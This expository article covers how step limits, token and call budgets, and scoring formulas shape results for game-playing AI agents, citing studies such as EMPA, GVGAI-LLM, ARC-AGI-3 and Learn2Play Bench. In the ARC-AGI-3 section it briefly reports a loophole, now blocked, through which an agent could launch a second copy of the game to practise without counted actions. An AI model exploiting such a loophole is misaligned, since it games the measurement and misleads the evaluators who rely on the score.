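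| 1 | basic control and timing | 3 | *Breakout*, *Stack* |
| 2 | fast reactions | 12 | *Flappy Bird*, *Temple Run 2* |
| 3 | finding a way through space | 11 | *Pac-Man*, *Wolfenstein 3D* |
| 4 | reasoning with symbols and planning | 5 | *Minesweeper*, *Wordle* |
| 5 | managing several goals in an open world | 3 | *Monkey Mart*, a *Minecraft* clone |

The grouping is meant to help explain failures. If a model does badly on *Breakout* and *Stack*, which need little planning, the cause is probably poor timing or misreading the screen. Averaging scores by ordinary genre would hide this, because *Stack* would be grouped with *Wordle* as a puzzle game.

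Agents made the most progress on levels 4 and 2 and much less on levels 1 and 5, so the scores don't follow the order of difficulty that the five levels suggest. The scores are also an imprecise measure of difficulty, because Ouyang and colleagues define progress as the share of the distance from the starting score to a target score, and each task has its own target. A higher target for *Breakout* would make level 1 look harder without any change to the game.

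The results also can't show transfer between levels, because the agents don't play level 1 as preparation for level 2 and their memory holds only the most recent rounds of play. A high score on level 4 therefore doesn't mean that a model used skills from level 3. Playing *Wolfenstein 3D* would also teach a model little that helps with *Wordle*.

To use the grouping to test transfer, researchers would have to let an agent keep its experience from one game, then compare it on another game with a copy that lacks that experience. They would naturally start with games in the same level. *Flappy Bird* and *GeoDash*, for example, both depend on well-timed taps, so an agent that has learned in one to allow for the delay between an action and its effect might need fewer attempts at the other.

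## Setting step limits and call budgets, and scoring within them

The choice of what to count and when to stop a test can decide which agent scores better. An agent that reuses what it has learned should need fewer resources on a new level, but agents use different resources. TheoryCoder-2 used fewer tokens by keeping its files, while a reinforcement learning agent uses no tokens and may need millions of moves. Every test also needs a stopping point, since an agent that keeps walking into a wall may never win or lose.

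### What a budget can limit

| Quantity | Agents it favors | Agents it puts at a disadvantage |
|---|---|---|
| Game steps | those that think or simulate for a long time between moves | reinforcement learning agents, which learn from very many moves |
| Episodes | those that explore at length in each attempt | those that learn by losing quickly and often |
| Wall-clock time | search agents and small trained networks | language models that reason at length |
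| Model calls | those that plan many moves per call | those that call the model before every move |
| Tokens | those with short prompts and short answers | those that keep a long history or write out their reasoning |
| Money | cheap models, and harnesses that resend the same text | large models at full price |
| Revisions of a world model | those that collect a lot of evidence, then rewrite the whole program | those that repair one rule at a time |

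Limiting one quantity doesn't limit the others. A token budget, for example, doesn't constrain a search agent, and a limit on revisions only makes sense for agents that write a program in distinct versions.

A time limit can heavily favor one kind of agent. The GVGAI competition allows 40 milliseconds per move. Li and colleagues timed six language models from 2024 and 2025, and even the fastest, Gemini-2.0-flash, took about one second per move, so none of them would have met the limit. o3-mini took 36 seconds and DeepSeek's reasoning model took 166, though some of the measured time is the provider's delay rather than the agent's. At 36 seconds per move, o3-mini would need 20 hours for a game of 2,000 frames, which a search agent finishes in 80 seconds. Tests of language models therefore usually pause the game while waiting for the model's move, which removes most of the time pressure from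 a game like *Aliens*.

Money is hard to compare because the same tokens can have different prices. Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, converted all tokens to the price of one output token:

```
cost tokens = cached input / 60 + new input / 6 + output
```

Providers charge less for cached input, which is text they have kept from an earlier call. For example, a call with 4,800 input tokens and 200 output tokens counts as 1,000 cost tokens if all the input is new, but 400 if 4,000 of the input tokens are cached. Rodionov ran the experiments through subscriptions, where caching was common. In a preliminary test billed per token, much less of the input was cached, and the bill was about five times the projection. A limit in dollars therefore depends partly on how the researcher pays.

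### Choosing the limit

The room below is the largest layout of the key-and-exit game in Jiwatode and colleagues' spatial study, with the avatar two cells below its usual start.

```
wwwwwwwwww
w...w....w
w.w.w.ww.w
wAw.k.w..w
w.www.w..w
w...w.w..w
www.w.w..w
w...w....w
w.wwwwwe.w
wwwwwwwwww
```

For a 100-cell level whose shortest solution takes 15 steps, seven to the key and eight more to the exit, a limit based on layout size might allow four steps per cell, or 400. That is easy to calculate for any generated layout, but it gives far more slack in an open room than in a winding maze of the same size. A limit of five times the shortest solution would allow 75 steps. This adjusts for the length of the route but requires a solver to find the shortest solution.

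The shortest solution also assumes that the player knows the rules. In the small room described earlier, the best route takes 8 moves, but an agent that tries the exit before it has the key needs 11 and would fail under a limit of 10. Basing the limit on how many moves people take allows for exploration, since people who don't know the rules have to explore too. But then somebody has to play every layout.

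The VGDL file for this game sets a limit of 6,000 time steps, or 400 times the length of the shortest solution above. With thinking switched on, the study's largest model took an average of 76 seconds per step, so a stuck agent would run for more than five days before reaching the limit unless something else stopped it.

For language models, the limiting factor is often cost. GVGAI-LLM uses 5,000 to 8,000 tokens per step, so a full game of 2,000 steps takes 10 to 16 million tokens. Li and colleagues couldn't afford to include Gemini-3-flash or either DeepSeek model in their test with a history of earlier moves.

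### Minigrid's reward

Many scores include the step limit in their formula, so changing the limit changes the score even if the agent plays exactly the same way. Minigrid's reward for a win is:

```
reward = 1 - 0.9 × (steps taken / step limit)
```

An agent that loses earns zero. An agent that wins in 50 steps earns 0.55 if the limit is 100 steps and 0.91 if it is 500. Two papers may therefore report average rewards of 0.55 and 0.91 for identical play on the same layouts.

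The step limit can change how agents rank. Suppose agent A wins 60 percent of its episodes, taking 50 steps per win, and agent B wins 40 percent, taking 10 steps per win. Neither would win more often with more time. A ranks first if the limit is at least 50 steps, but under a limit of 30 steps B ranks first because A wins no episodes.

| Agent | Average reward, limit of 100 | Average reward, limit of 500 |
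|---|---|---|
| A | 0.330 | 0.546 |
| B | 0.364 | 0.393 |

B scores higher under the short limit because speed matters more there. Under the long limit, nearly any win earns almost the full reward, so A scores higher by winning more often.

A reader can separate the two effects if the paper gives the win rate and the limit:

```
average steps per win = limit × (1 - average reward / win rate) / 0.9
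```

Dividing agent A's mean reward of 0.330 by its win rate of 0.6 gives 0.55 per win, which corresponds to an average of 50 steps in the formula when the limit is 100. Without the win rate, a reader can't tell a slow, reliable agent from a fast, unreliable one.

### Efficiency on an unfinished game

Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, compared EMPA, an agent that works out a game's rules in VGDL, with people and with reinforcement learning agents. They wanted one number for both how far a player gets and how quickly:

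```
efficiency = (levels completed / levels in game) × (levels completed / steps to completion)
```

In this study a level is a layout. In the game *Bait*, the player pushes boxes into holes to clear a path to a key, which unlocks the exit. EMPA won all five layouts in fewer than 1,000 steps, so its efficiency was more than 5/5 × 5/1,000, or 0.005. DDQN, a reinforcement learning agent, needed 250,000 steps to win the first two layouts and won no more before its run ended at one million steps.

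DDQN never completed the game, so it is unclear what its "steps to completion" should be. The paper's Methods section defines steps as the player's actions and caps DDQN's runs at one million steps, but doesn't give a rule for unfinished games.

| Steps counted for DDQN | DDQN's efficiency | EMPA's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 250,000, up to its last win | 0.0000032 | more than 1,500 times |
| 1,000,000, up to the end of its run | 0.0000008 | more than 6,000 times |

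EMPA is far ahead either way, but both choices have a flaw. DDQN won its first layout about as fast as people did. If that took 200 steps, its efficiency after that win, counting steps up to the last win, was 1/5 × 1/200, or 0.001. Winning the second layout at step 250,000 then lowered its score by a factor of about 300, so an agent would have scored higher by stopping after one easy win.

Counting to the end of the run fixes that, because another win then always raises the score, but it also makes the score depend on the cap. If DDQN had run for ten million steps without winning anything more, its efficiency would have fallen by another factor of ten.

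This formula doesn't include planning in the step count. EMPA's long-term planner could imagine up to 1,000 states while looking for a plan, and it doubled that limit after repeated failures. Each game had a total time budget of 24 hours. Leaving out planning is reasonable if the aim is to measure how much experience a player needs, but it makes the score a poor measure of how much computation the agent needs.

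Counting actions rather than frames also made the comparison with people fairer. The game kept running while a person decided which key to press but paused for the programs, so a frame count would have included people's decision time but not the programs'.

### Scores that depend on the other agents

GVGAI-LLM has two measures that use the results themselves as a reference point:

```
step efficiency   = 1 - average steps in won runs / most steps taken in any run
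normalized reward = (reward - lowest reward) / (highest reward - lowest reward)
```

Suppose an agent always wins a layout in 50 steps and the longest run by any agent takes 100. The first agent's step efficiency is then 0.5. If the researchers add a weak agent that wanders for 2,000 steps, the first agent's efficiency rises to 0.975. Using only the agent's own runs as the reference would be worse, because the first agent would then score zero.

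The normalized reward has the same problem. Li and colleagues say they scale rewards for each agent and level, but they define the lowest and highest rewards as those across all trials, so it is unclear whether the range covers one agent or all of them. If it covers one agent, an agent that earns the highest possible reward in every run scores zero, because its reward never rises above its own minimum. If it covers all agents, adding an agent can change every score.

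Adding an agent to the comparison can reverse the ranking of two others whose play hasn't changed, because the benchmark normalizes reward over the range earned by all agents. The overall score averages this normalized reward with three other measures: the win rate, the share of steps that have an effect, and the number of steps, inverted so that fewer is better. Suppose agent A earns 10 points on a layout, agent B earns 8, and the range over all agents is 6 to 10. A's normalized reward is then 1 and B's is 0.5. If the other three measures average 0.5 for A and 0.6 for B, A's overall score is 0.625 and B's is 0.575. If the researchers then add an agent that earns no points, B's normalized reward rises to 0.8 and its overall score to 0.65, while A's overall score stays at 0.625.

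The overall score also includes the inverse of the number of steps, which rewards an agent for losing quickly. Another part, the share of steps that have an effect, doesn't count standing still, so an agent loses points for sensibly waiting for a gap in traffic.

Some of the published figures don't follow the formula. In the test of all 118 games, GPT-4o-mini won none of its runs of *Aliens*, so it has no average number of steps in won runs, yet its published step efficiency is 0.705. The win rates are much easier to interpret. If a single efficiency score is necessary, basing it on fixed reference points, such as the shortest solution and the step limit, would keep it from changing when new agents are added.

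### Planning several moves per call

A call budget favors agents that do more with each call. An agent that asks its language model for one move at a time needs 120 calls for 120 steps, or 600,000 to 960,000 tokens at 5,000 to 8,000 tokens per call. An agent that asks for ten moves at a time needs 12 calls and, if each call stays the same length, 60,000 to 96,000 tokens.

With a budget of 12 calls, the first agent can't win the 15-move room above, however well it plays, while the second can win it in two calls.

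Jiwatode and colleagues measured what happens when a model plans one, five or ten moves per call. The averages below cover runs with and without thinking mode.

| Moves per call | Wins, all four models (%) | Seconds per step, all four | Wins, largest model (%) | Seconds per step, largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.8 | 53.1 | 33.3 | 62.4 |
| 5 | 26.2 | 40.3 | 39.2 | 31.5 |
| 10 | 31.0 | 29.9 | 54.2 | 20.7 |

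Longer plans won more games and saved time, though time fell less than the number of calls did. Assuming the largest model carried out all ten moves of each plan, a ten-move call took about 207 seconds, more than three times as long as a one-move call. Token use probably doesn't fall tenfold either, because the model writes out more reasoning per call.

The higher win rate is more surprising, since an agent that plans one move at a time can correct itself after every step. Part of the explanation may be that each call can fail, for example when the model gets stuck in an endless loop of reasoning. If one call in a hundred fails, an agent gets through 40 calls without a failure 67 percent of the time, and through four calls 96 percent of the time. But the share of the largest model's runs that reached an ending rose only from 82.5 percent with single moves to 90.8 percent with ten-move plans.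 Among the runs that reached an ending, it won 40 percent with single moves and 60 percent with ten-move plans, so planning the whole route at once seems to have helped the navigation too.

Nothing else moves in these three games, so a plan can't go out of date while the agent carries it out, but in *Zelda* a monster could step into the path after the third move. The smallest model gained nothing from longer plans and won less than 1 percent of its runs at every setting.

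### Two minutes of play, or twenty

*AI GAMESTORE* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2026) gave people and language models the same amount of game time. A language model wrote simplified versions of 100 popular games from the App Store and Steam, and people tested and corrected them. Each of the 106 participants played ten games for two minutes per game.

Like the human players, the seven models, all from 2025, got two minutes of play in each game, but for them the game paused after every second. During each pause, the model received recent screenshots and its own notes, then chose actions for the next second, which was divided into five equal steps. This took 120 calls per game, and many of the models needed at least 20 minutes to play the two minutes.

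The best models averaged about 8 percent of the typical human score. They did about equally badly on puzzles and other games with little time pressure, so slow reactions don't seem to be the main reason for the low scores.

The exact percentage depends on how the scoring treats failure. Ying and colleagues set the median human score in each game to 100, raised any score below 1 to 1, and took the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together. Without a minimum, a single zero would make the average zero. An agent that scores 100 on half the games and 0 on the rest gets √(100 × 1), or 10. With a minimum of 0.1, the same agent would get about 3. The real models scored below 1 on 30 to 40 percent of the games, so the minimum has a large effect on their averages. The order of the models is less sensitive to it, though most of the differences between them were too small to be statistically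 significant.

Models given the same 120 calls used very different numbers of tokens, with medians per game ranging from 108,000 for GPT-5.2 to 382,000 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Ying and colleagues also tried a coding agent, Claude Code with Opus 4.6, on ten of the games with the same 120 steps. It averaged 12.5 percent of the human score, compared with 5.9 percent for Opus 4.5 in the ordinary harness, and used 61 percent more tokens. This is weak evidence that the coding agent plays better, because the model and the harness both changed and, with ten games, the margin of error on the lower score runs from about 2 to 17 percent. But it does show that an agent can use many more tokens under the same call limit.

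### Limited moves and free simulation in ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in 2026, measures agents mainly by the number of actions they take. It is a set of abstract turn-based games, each with a series of levels to complete in order. The agent isn't told what its actions do, how the game works or how to win. It can restart the current level at any time, but the restart counts as an action. It can't return to completed levels.

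According to Rodionov, the benchmark has no fixed limit on actions per level, but wasted actions lower the score. For each completed level, it compares the number of actions the agent took with the number people needed when they first played the game. It then combines the level results into a score for each game and averages the game scores.

Later levels appear to count for more in the published scores. In one six-level game, agents that completed a single level scored 4.76 out of 100. That is 1/21 of the total, and the numbers from one to six add up to 21, so the first level seems to have a weight of one and the last a weight of six. With those weights, an agent that ran out of budget on the last level would lose 29 percent of the game's score.

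An agent also can't make up for being slow on one level by being much faster than people on another. One of Rodionov's agents used fewer than half as many total actions as people did and still scored slightly below 100.

Rodionov's July 2026 study tested language-model agents that could write and run code. Each agent could take up to 1,500 actions per level in the real game, but could try unlimited moves in simulations it had written itself. In an earlier version of the software, an agent could start a second copy of the real game and experiment there without using up any actions. The study's software blocks this, because uncounted practice in the real game would have made the action count meaningless.

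One agent only had to keep a written description of the game's rules. Another had to maintain a program that simulated the game, simplify it regularly, and check that it reproduced every recorded screen exactly. Both used gpt-5.6-sol at its highest reasoning setting and played the 183 levels of the 25 public games.

| Player | Levels completed | Actions | Score | Cost tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
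| Agent with a written description | 183 | 10,111 | 95.97 | 30.6 |
| Agent with a checked program | 183 | 7,758 | 98.77 | 103.5 |
| People (baseline) | 183 | 17,135 | | |

The agent with the checked program used 23 percent fewer actions but more than three times as many cost tokens, or about 31,000 extra for each action it saved. It is the better agent by ARC-AGI-3's scoring but would be the worse one under a tight token budget. Each agent played each game only once. The model also came out after these games were public, so its training may have included information about them.

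Free simulation alone did not consistently raise scores. In the main part of the study, which used two older models at two levels of reasoning effort, Rodionov also tested agents that had to maintain a program but not simplify or check it. Their scores differed from those of agents that kept a written description by −0.6, +4.1, −7.7 and −2.8 points. Agents with a simplified and checked program did best in all four comparisons, at 1.8 to 3.3 times the cost of a written description. However, all the agents could run short scripts, so those with a written description could also simulate moves when they saw a use for it.

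The cap of 1,500 actions was also much stricter on some levels than on others. It allowed 16 times the roughly 94 actions people needed on an average level, but only 2.6 times the 578 they needed on the longest. Rodionov recommends a higher limit for future tests that aim for the best possible score.

A limit based on human play would have been fairer to the long levels, but it would have cut off some successes on the short ones. In a run that Rodionov excluded for technical reasons, an agent took 1,008 actions to complete a level that people completed in 61. A limit of five times the human figure would have stopped the agent at 305 actions, and the run would have counted as a failure.

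### What a cut-off hides

When an agent reaches the step limit without winning, the researcher learns only that it needed more steps, not how many more or whether it would ever have won. Statisticians call such an observation censored. Counting it as a win at the limit makes the agent look faster than it is, and leaving it out makes the agent look faster and more reliable.

Two runs stopped at the cut-off can look the same even if one agent was making slow progress through a maze and the other had pushed a Sokoban box against a wall and could no longer win. In deterministic games like these, running a solver from the final position can often show whether the level was still winnable.

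If the avatar dies and the episode ends there, the run is a loss, not a censored observation, because more time wouldn't have helped. If the agent can try again, the step count should continue across attempts.

In the spatial study, only 60 percent of the runs with thinking mode on finished. The models won 43 percent of all runs in this mode, which would be their win rate if every unfinished run had gone on to fail. If every unfinished run had gone on to succeed, the rate would be 84 percent, so the choice of how to count these runs matters when comparing models.

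| Model, thinking on | Wins, all runs (%) | Runs that finished (%) | Wins, finished runs only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | 47 | 88 | 53 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 54 | 61 | 88 |

The larger model is 7 points ahead over all runs and 35 points ahead among finished runs. The 7-point lead is the better guide to choosing an agent that works, since an agent that never answers doesn't win. The 35-point lead is closer to a measure of navigation, but it probably overstates the larger model's advantage, because that model's unfinished runs may have been on the hardest layouts.

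If every run has the same limit, the simplest remedy is to plot the share of runs that have won by each step. The curve shows how quickly the wins came and whether they were still coming when the test ended. A curve that is flat by the end suggests that a higher limit wouldn't help much.

Runs that stop at different points, because a server fails or the money runs out, need a survival curve. Medical researchers use the same method when patients leave a study early. Each time one or more runs win, the researcher multiplies the share still unsolved by the fraction of the remaining runs that did not win at that step. Runs that have stopped early no longer count among those remaining. Take ten runs with a limit of 100 steps:

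| Step | What happens | Runs still going just before | Share still unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 runs win | 10 | 0.80 |
| 30 | 1 run crashes | 8 | 0.80 |
| 40 | 1 run wins | 7 | 0.80 × 6/7 = 0.69 |
| 50 | 2 runs crash | 6 | 0.69 |
| 80 | 2 runs win | 4 | 0.69 × 2/4 = 0.34 |
| 100 | 2 runs reach the limit | 2 | 0.34 |

The estimated success rate within 100 steps is 66 percent. Counting the crashed runs as failures would give 50 percent, and leaving them out would give 71 percent.

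This method assumes that the runs that crashed would have done about as well as those that continued. That is reasonable if random server restarts caused the crashes, but not if the agent's own mistakes did. The assumption can also fail for human players. Tsividis and colleagues let participants give up on a game after several minutes without progress, and those who did were probably doing worse than those who carried on.

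Repeating failed runs can introduce a similar bias. Rodionov points out that an agent that struggles takes longer, so it is more likely to be playing when something breaks. Replacing only the interrupted runs would tend to remove bad results and give the agent another chance. So if one game failed beyond recovery, Rodionov discarded all 25 and started again. This happened once, after a server restarted, and the discarded set included the 1,008-action level. Discarding the whole set reduces the bias but may not remove it, because a set with long struggles in it is still more likely to be interrupted.

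Curves also show when the ranking of two agents reverses. The figures below are invented, but they fit the usual pattern for a language model that plays without training and a reinforcement learning agent that needs practice. The step counts include practice.

| Total game steps | Language model, layouts won (%) | Reinforcement learning agent, layouts won (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 60 | 0 |
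| 10,000 | 62 | 5 |
| 100,000 | 62 | 55 |
| 1,000,000 | 62 | 95 |

The language model would win by a wide margin in a test that stopped at 10,000 steps, but the other agent would win in one that stopped at a million. Both results would be valid, but a paper that reported only one wouldn't show that the ranking depends on the step budget.

The unit on the horizontal axis matters as much as the length of the curve. Rodionov's agent with the checked program finishes the 183 levels in the fewest actions, but the agent with the written description uses the fewest cost tokens, less than a third as many as the agent with the checked program.

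## How people and agents carry rules from one level to the next

A person who learns on one level that an exit needs a key doesn't have to relearn it on the next. To test whether agents can do the same, researchers hide the rules, have people and agents play a series of levels, and compare their progress. The results depend heavily on what an agent knows before it starts and on what counts as progress.

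### EMPA

EMPA, from 2021, was an early attempt to match the speed at which people learn a new game. Tsividis and colleagues took 27 VGDL games, 17 of them from GVGAI, and made variants with different objects, behavior or winning conditions, bringing the total to 90. Each game has four to six layouts with the same rules. The 300 participants played six games each, so each game had 20 players. They knew only which keys they could press and that they should figure out how each game worked. All objects were plain squares, and the colors differed from person to person, so nobody could tell what an object was by looking at it.

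EMPA searches for the VGDL description that best explains what it has seen. With ten kinds of object, there are more than 3.6 × 10^37 possible descriptions. EMPA compares them using Bayes' rule:

```
probability of the rules, given the play
    is proportional to
probability of the play, given the rules × starting probability of the rules
```

Every description starts with the same probability, so only evidence from play can make one more likely than another. For example, the exit in the key-and-exit game could follow one of three rules, and the correct rule might predict each collision with 99 percent certainty.

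| Possible rule | At the start | After the exit blocks an avatar without the key | After the exit opens for an avatar with the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exit always opens. | 33% | 0.5% | 1% |
| The exit never opens. | 33% | about 50% | 1% |
| The exit opens only with the key. | 33% | about 50% | 98% |

EMPA simplifies this calculation by keeping only the most probable set of collision rules. When a collision contradicts a rule, EMPA adds the smallest condition that explains the exception, such as carrying at least one key.

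EMPA assumes that objects of the same color behave alike and that a collision has the same result every time, so it can usually learn a rule from one collision. It therefore plans routes to objects it hasn't touched. When the avatar picks something up, EMPA treats the avatar's collisions as untested again, so it would go back to a locked exit after getting the key.

On a new layout, EMPA already has the rules and mainly needs a new plan. The study's efficiency formula rewards winning more layouts in fewer steps. By this measure, EMPA came within a factor of ten of people on 79 of the 90 games and did better than them on about two thirds. That range is wide enough that it could include an agent that needs 3,000 steps where people need 300. But DDQN, the reinforcement learning agent, was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient on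 22.

DDQN and EMPA differed in transfer on the game *Butterflies*, in which the player must catch butterflies before the insects touch all the cocoons. DDQN won the first four layouts in as few as 20,000 steps but couldn't win the fifth within a million, because its obstacles were arranged slightly differently. EMPA won all five within 1,000 steps.

But EMPA started with a lot of knowledge that DDQN lacked. It knew which object was its avatar and which were walls, and it described rules in a subset of the language used to write the games. People usually finished these games within 1,000 actions, a point at which DDQN was still moving mostly at random. Tsividis and colleagues present the gap as a measure of how much human-like background knowledge could help, rather than as a comparison of equally informed learners.

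EMPA's success depended on planned exploration as well as a suitable rule language. When the researchers replaced its planned exploration with random moves, EMPA failed about as many games as DDQN. In a game where the player must fetch a key and then open a door, random moves rarely get far enough to reveal the winning condition.

### Discovering a solution and repeating it

Botos, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Reason to Play*, gave similar games to eight reasoning models (language models with a thinking mode). Five were versions of Qwen3.5, with 9 to 397 billion parameters, and three came from DeepSeek. The human data came from 32 people who had each played six games, with nine levels per game, in a brain scanner. The researchers count twelve games because two groups of participants played slightly different sets of six, but only seven of the twelve are distinct.

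Later levels add rules as well as new layouts. In some later levels of *Bait*, for example, the player has to make the key by pushing metal into a mold.

The models received each object's color and position as text, along with general advice about grid games and how to discover rules. They kept a record of all their moves and reasoning. Even a color name can suggest a meaning. In one run, DeepSeek V3.2 touched an object labeled GOLD, which killed its avatar, and it wrote in its reasoning that one might have expected gold to be treasure.

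A model had to win a level twice in a row before it could advance, so Botos and colleagues could measure both discovery and execution on the same level. Discovery is the number of steps up to the first win, including failed attempts. Execution is the number of steps in each later win. A player who understands why the first win worked should be able to leave out the mistakes and win faster the next time.

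| Player | Levels won at least once (%) | Median steps per repeat win |
|---|---|---|
| People | 75 | 32 |
| Reasoning models | 11 to 65 | 45 to 88 |
| EMPA | 64 | 34 |
| DDQN | 28 | 189 |

The models took about as many steps as people to discover a solution, but more to repeat it. Their reasoning records suggest this was because some models replayed the exact route that had won the first time, even when they had already described a shorter one. A model might go to the door, then the key, then back to the door, although the first attempt had shown that it needed the key first. Smaller models also replayed their route even when moving characters were in different places.

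This habit was weaker in larger Qwen models and almost absent in the DeepSeek models, so it can't explain why every model had a longer median than people did. Part of the difference may come from the levels, because each median covers only the levels that the player won. A model that wins long, difficult levels can have a longer median than one that wins only short ones.

The discovery figures have a similar problem because they leave out levels the player never won, which makes weak players look faster. Qwen3.5-9B won only 12 of 108 levels, but its first wins took about 61 steps, compared with 73 for people. Both step counts are averages of each game's median.

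### People moved on without winning

The win rates in the table are not fully comparable because people and models played under different rules. People played each level for 60 seconds and then moved on, whether or not they had won. A model that failed a level got no further, and its unplayed levels apparently counted as failures. Under the rule for people, a player with a 75 percent chance of winning any level would win 75 percent of the nine levels on average. If the first failure ended the game and unplayed levels counted as failures, the same player would average 31 percent.

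Botos and colleagues apply the stricter two-wins rule to the human data in some of their analyses. But the 75 percent figure almost exactly matches the original results, in which people failed to win 24.4 percent of levels, so it seems to include levels that people would not have reached under the two-wins rule.

Elsewhere, the paper gives win rates of 50 percent for Qwen3.5-9B and 87 percent for DeepSeek V3.2, instead of 11 and 65. The higher figures probably count only the levels a model reached. Qwen3.5-9B won 12 levels in twelve games, and if it then failed one level in each game, it won half of the 24 it tried. By this count DeepSeek V3.2 did better than people, who won 76 percent, but the count omits the levels after its failures. The fairest estimate for DeepSeek V3.2 is probably between 65 and 87 percent.

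Without written reasoning, DeepSeek V3.2 fell from 65 to 18 percent and the largest Qwen model fell from 55 to 19 percent. This change both stopped the models from reasoning before each move and removed their earlier reasoning from the record, so the results don't show how much of the benefit came from remembering earlier conclusions.

The records contain good examples of reuse. In a run of *Zelda*, DeepSeek V3.2 first moved up, saw the dark blue object move, and concluded that this was its avatar. After its first win, it inferred that it should carry the orange object to the green one and planned a direct route for the next attempt. In *Bait*, its reasoning was long at the start of an attempt and whenever it met a new interaction, then became shorter. This pattern weakened over later levels.

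The study has no comparison runs that start on later levels without knowledge from earlier ones, so it can't show how many steps that knowledge saved. Some later levels are also easier than the ones before them, as Botos and colleagues point out, so winning one after a failure isn't proof of learning.

The study also somewhat strengthens the case against DDQN. Botos and colleagues found seven errors in the DDQN program from a 2023 brain-imaging study by Tomov, Tsividis and others, including one that restricted random exploration to two of the six actions. It is unclear whether the 2021 comparison with EMPA had the same errors. The corrected agent, with settings tuned separately for each game, still won only 28 percent of levels. In the brain-imaging part of the new study, the reasoning models' internal activity predicted people's brain activity much better than DDQN's did.

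### Invented rules in Learn2Play Bench

Language models may recognize a Zelda-like game even when its objects appear only as colors. Learn2Play Bench (Li et al., National University of Singapore, October 2026) reduces the advantage of recognizing a game by using 20 text games whose rules are new and sometimes contrary to common sense. In *SynergyCorp*, for example, stealing a colleague's lunch can help the player get promoted, but hard work doesn't.

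The agent knows its goal and the available actions, plays several episodes, and can use what it learned in earlier ones. Ten of the games repeat exactly. The other ten are re-shuffled, so details such as characters or menus change between episodes but the rules stay the same. Scores are percentages of each game's reference score, which is usually the best possible score.

The learning slope is the slope of the straight line that best fits an agent's scores over its episodes:

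```
              sum of (t - average t) × (score_t - average score)
learning slope = --------------------------------------------------
                          sum of (t - average t)²
```

Here *t* is the episode number. An agent that scores 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 has a slope of 10 points per episode. An agent that scores 20 once and then 60 four times has a slope of 8, even though it learned faster and has a higher average, so the slope is best read together with the scores. In the main test, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average score (61.0) and a slope of 5.22, while Qwen 3.8 Max had the steepest slope (6.30) and an average score of 51.1.

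To test transfer, Li and colleagues had the agent play the re-shuffled games with either the same version repeated ten times or a different version each time. The table gives the learning slope in each case.

| Model | Same version each time | New version each time |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.90 | 2.23 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4.50 | 2.76 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 4.49 | 2.34 |
| Kimi K3 | 4.19 | 3.31 |
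| Claude Opus 5 | 4.10 | 3.51 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.72 | 1.78 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 3.16 | 3.57 |

Claude Sonnet 5 improved fastest of the seven models when the version stayed the same but came sixth when it changed. Over ten episodes, its slopes correspond to gains of about 44 points with the same version and 20 points with changing versions. Claude Opus 5 kept most of its improvement, with corresponding gains of about 37 and 32 points. A test that only repeated the same version would have given the wrong impression of which model learned the rules best.

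Sonnet 5's drop is probably real, while the changes for Opus 5 and Qwen 3.8 Max are small enough to be chance. Each slope averages three trials per game. The variation between trials in the main test suggests that the standard error of the change is roughly 0.9 for the two Claude models and 1.6 for Qwen. Qwen's figures also cover only nine of the ten games. Its higher slope with new versions therefore isn't good evidence that variety helped it learn.

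The benchmark includes something close to a blank restart, in which Opus 5 ran in a simpler harness and forgot everything between episodes. Its slope was −0.49 with the same version and −0.41 with new ones. Later episodes therefore weren't getting easier for this agent, which makes it more likely that the other agents improved through experience.

### Keeping the record or writing lessons

An agent that plays many episodes can keep a full record of them or reduce them to a few lessons. Li and colleagues compared six memory methods on three language models. One puts the full record of earlier games into the prompt, dropping the oldest games when they no longer fit. Reflexion writes lessons after each episode, EvoTest rewrites the agent's instructions, ReasoningBank collects short pieces of advice, and Agent Workflow Memory turns successful episodes into procedures.

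In the table, each pair of figures gives the average score and then the learning slope.

| Memory | Kimi K3 | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full record | 48.0; 4.69 | 48.2; 2.87 | 37.3; 1.56 |
| EvoTest | 48.0; 1.01 | 51.3; 2.52 | 31.8; 1.61 |
| Reflexion | 40.4; 3.35 | 48.8; 2.93 | 34.4; 0.97 |
| ReasoningBank | 40.1; 2.59 | 45.3; 2.85 | 32.5; 0.00 |
| Agent Workflow Memory | 37.0; 0.62 | 37.8; 0.43 | 28.9; −0.98 |
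| None | 31.9; 0.42 | 36.6; −1.08 | 30.5; 0.36 |

Keeping the full record clearly worked well with Kimi K3, where it had the steepest slope and tied for the best average. With Opus 5, EvoTest had a higher average and Reflexion had a slightly steeper slope, although the slopes of the top four methods are too close to rank. Summarizing experience often failed to improve on keeping all of it, but the results don't support a general rule that agents should keep everything.

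Agent Workflow Memory did little better than no memory, and with GPT-5 Mini it did worse. This may be partly because it learns only from successful episodes, so it can't use a failed attempt to leave without the key as evidence that the exit was locked.

A run of *GemForge*, where players combine ingredients to make valuable gems, shows how a written lesson can be too broad. An EvoTest agent tried to fuse jade with opal and got worthless slag. Its instructions later included a rule never to try fusing gems of that tier or the next, which ruled out combinations it had never tested. Its scores then stayed at 83 out of a possible 791.

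An agent can make this mistake even with full records. In another harness, Opus 5 could consult its earlier episodes, but after a failed fusion it also concluded that a whole class of gems couldn't be combined. It then repeated a plan worth 426 points. In both runs the agent generalized too broadly from one failure, and keeping records only helps if the agent rereads them.

Full records are also expensive. With Opus 5, they used about 3.5 million tokens per episode and cost about $3.09, compared with 0.5 million tokens and $0.79 for Reflexion.

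### Remembering what worked but not why

In *Poisoner*, the player chooses dishes for a king and has to infer what he likes from the dishes he accepts. In one run, GPT-5 Mini served the first dish on the menu at all three banquets in three different episodes. It wrote in its notes to keep choosing the first dish, although the king had both accepted and rejected dishes in that position. The menu changes between episodes, so the player can't learn the king's taste from a dish's position.

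Kimi K3 compared the dishes themselves. After two episodes it had worked out that sourness didn't matter. In the third, the king accepted a dish that wasn't hot, so Kimi K3 ruled out temperature and went on to test saltiness. Knowledge about which properties matter can be used with any menu.

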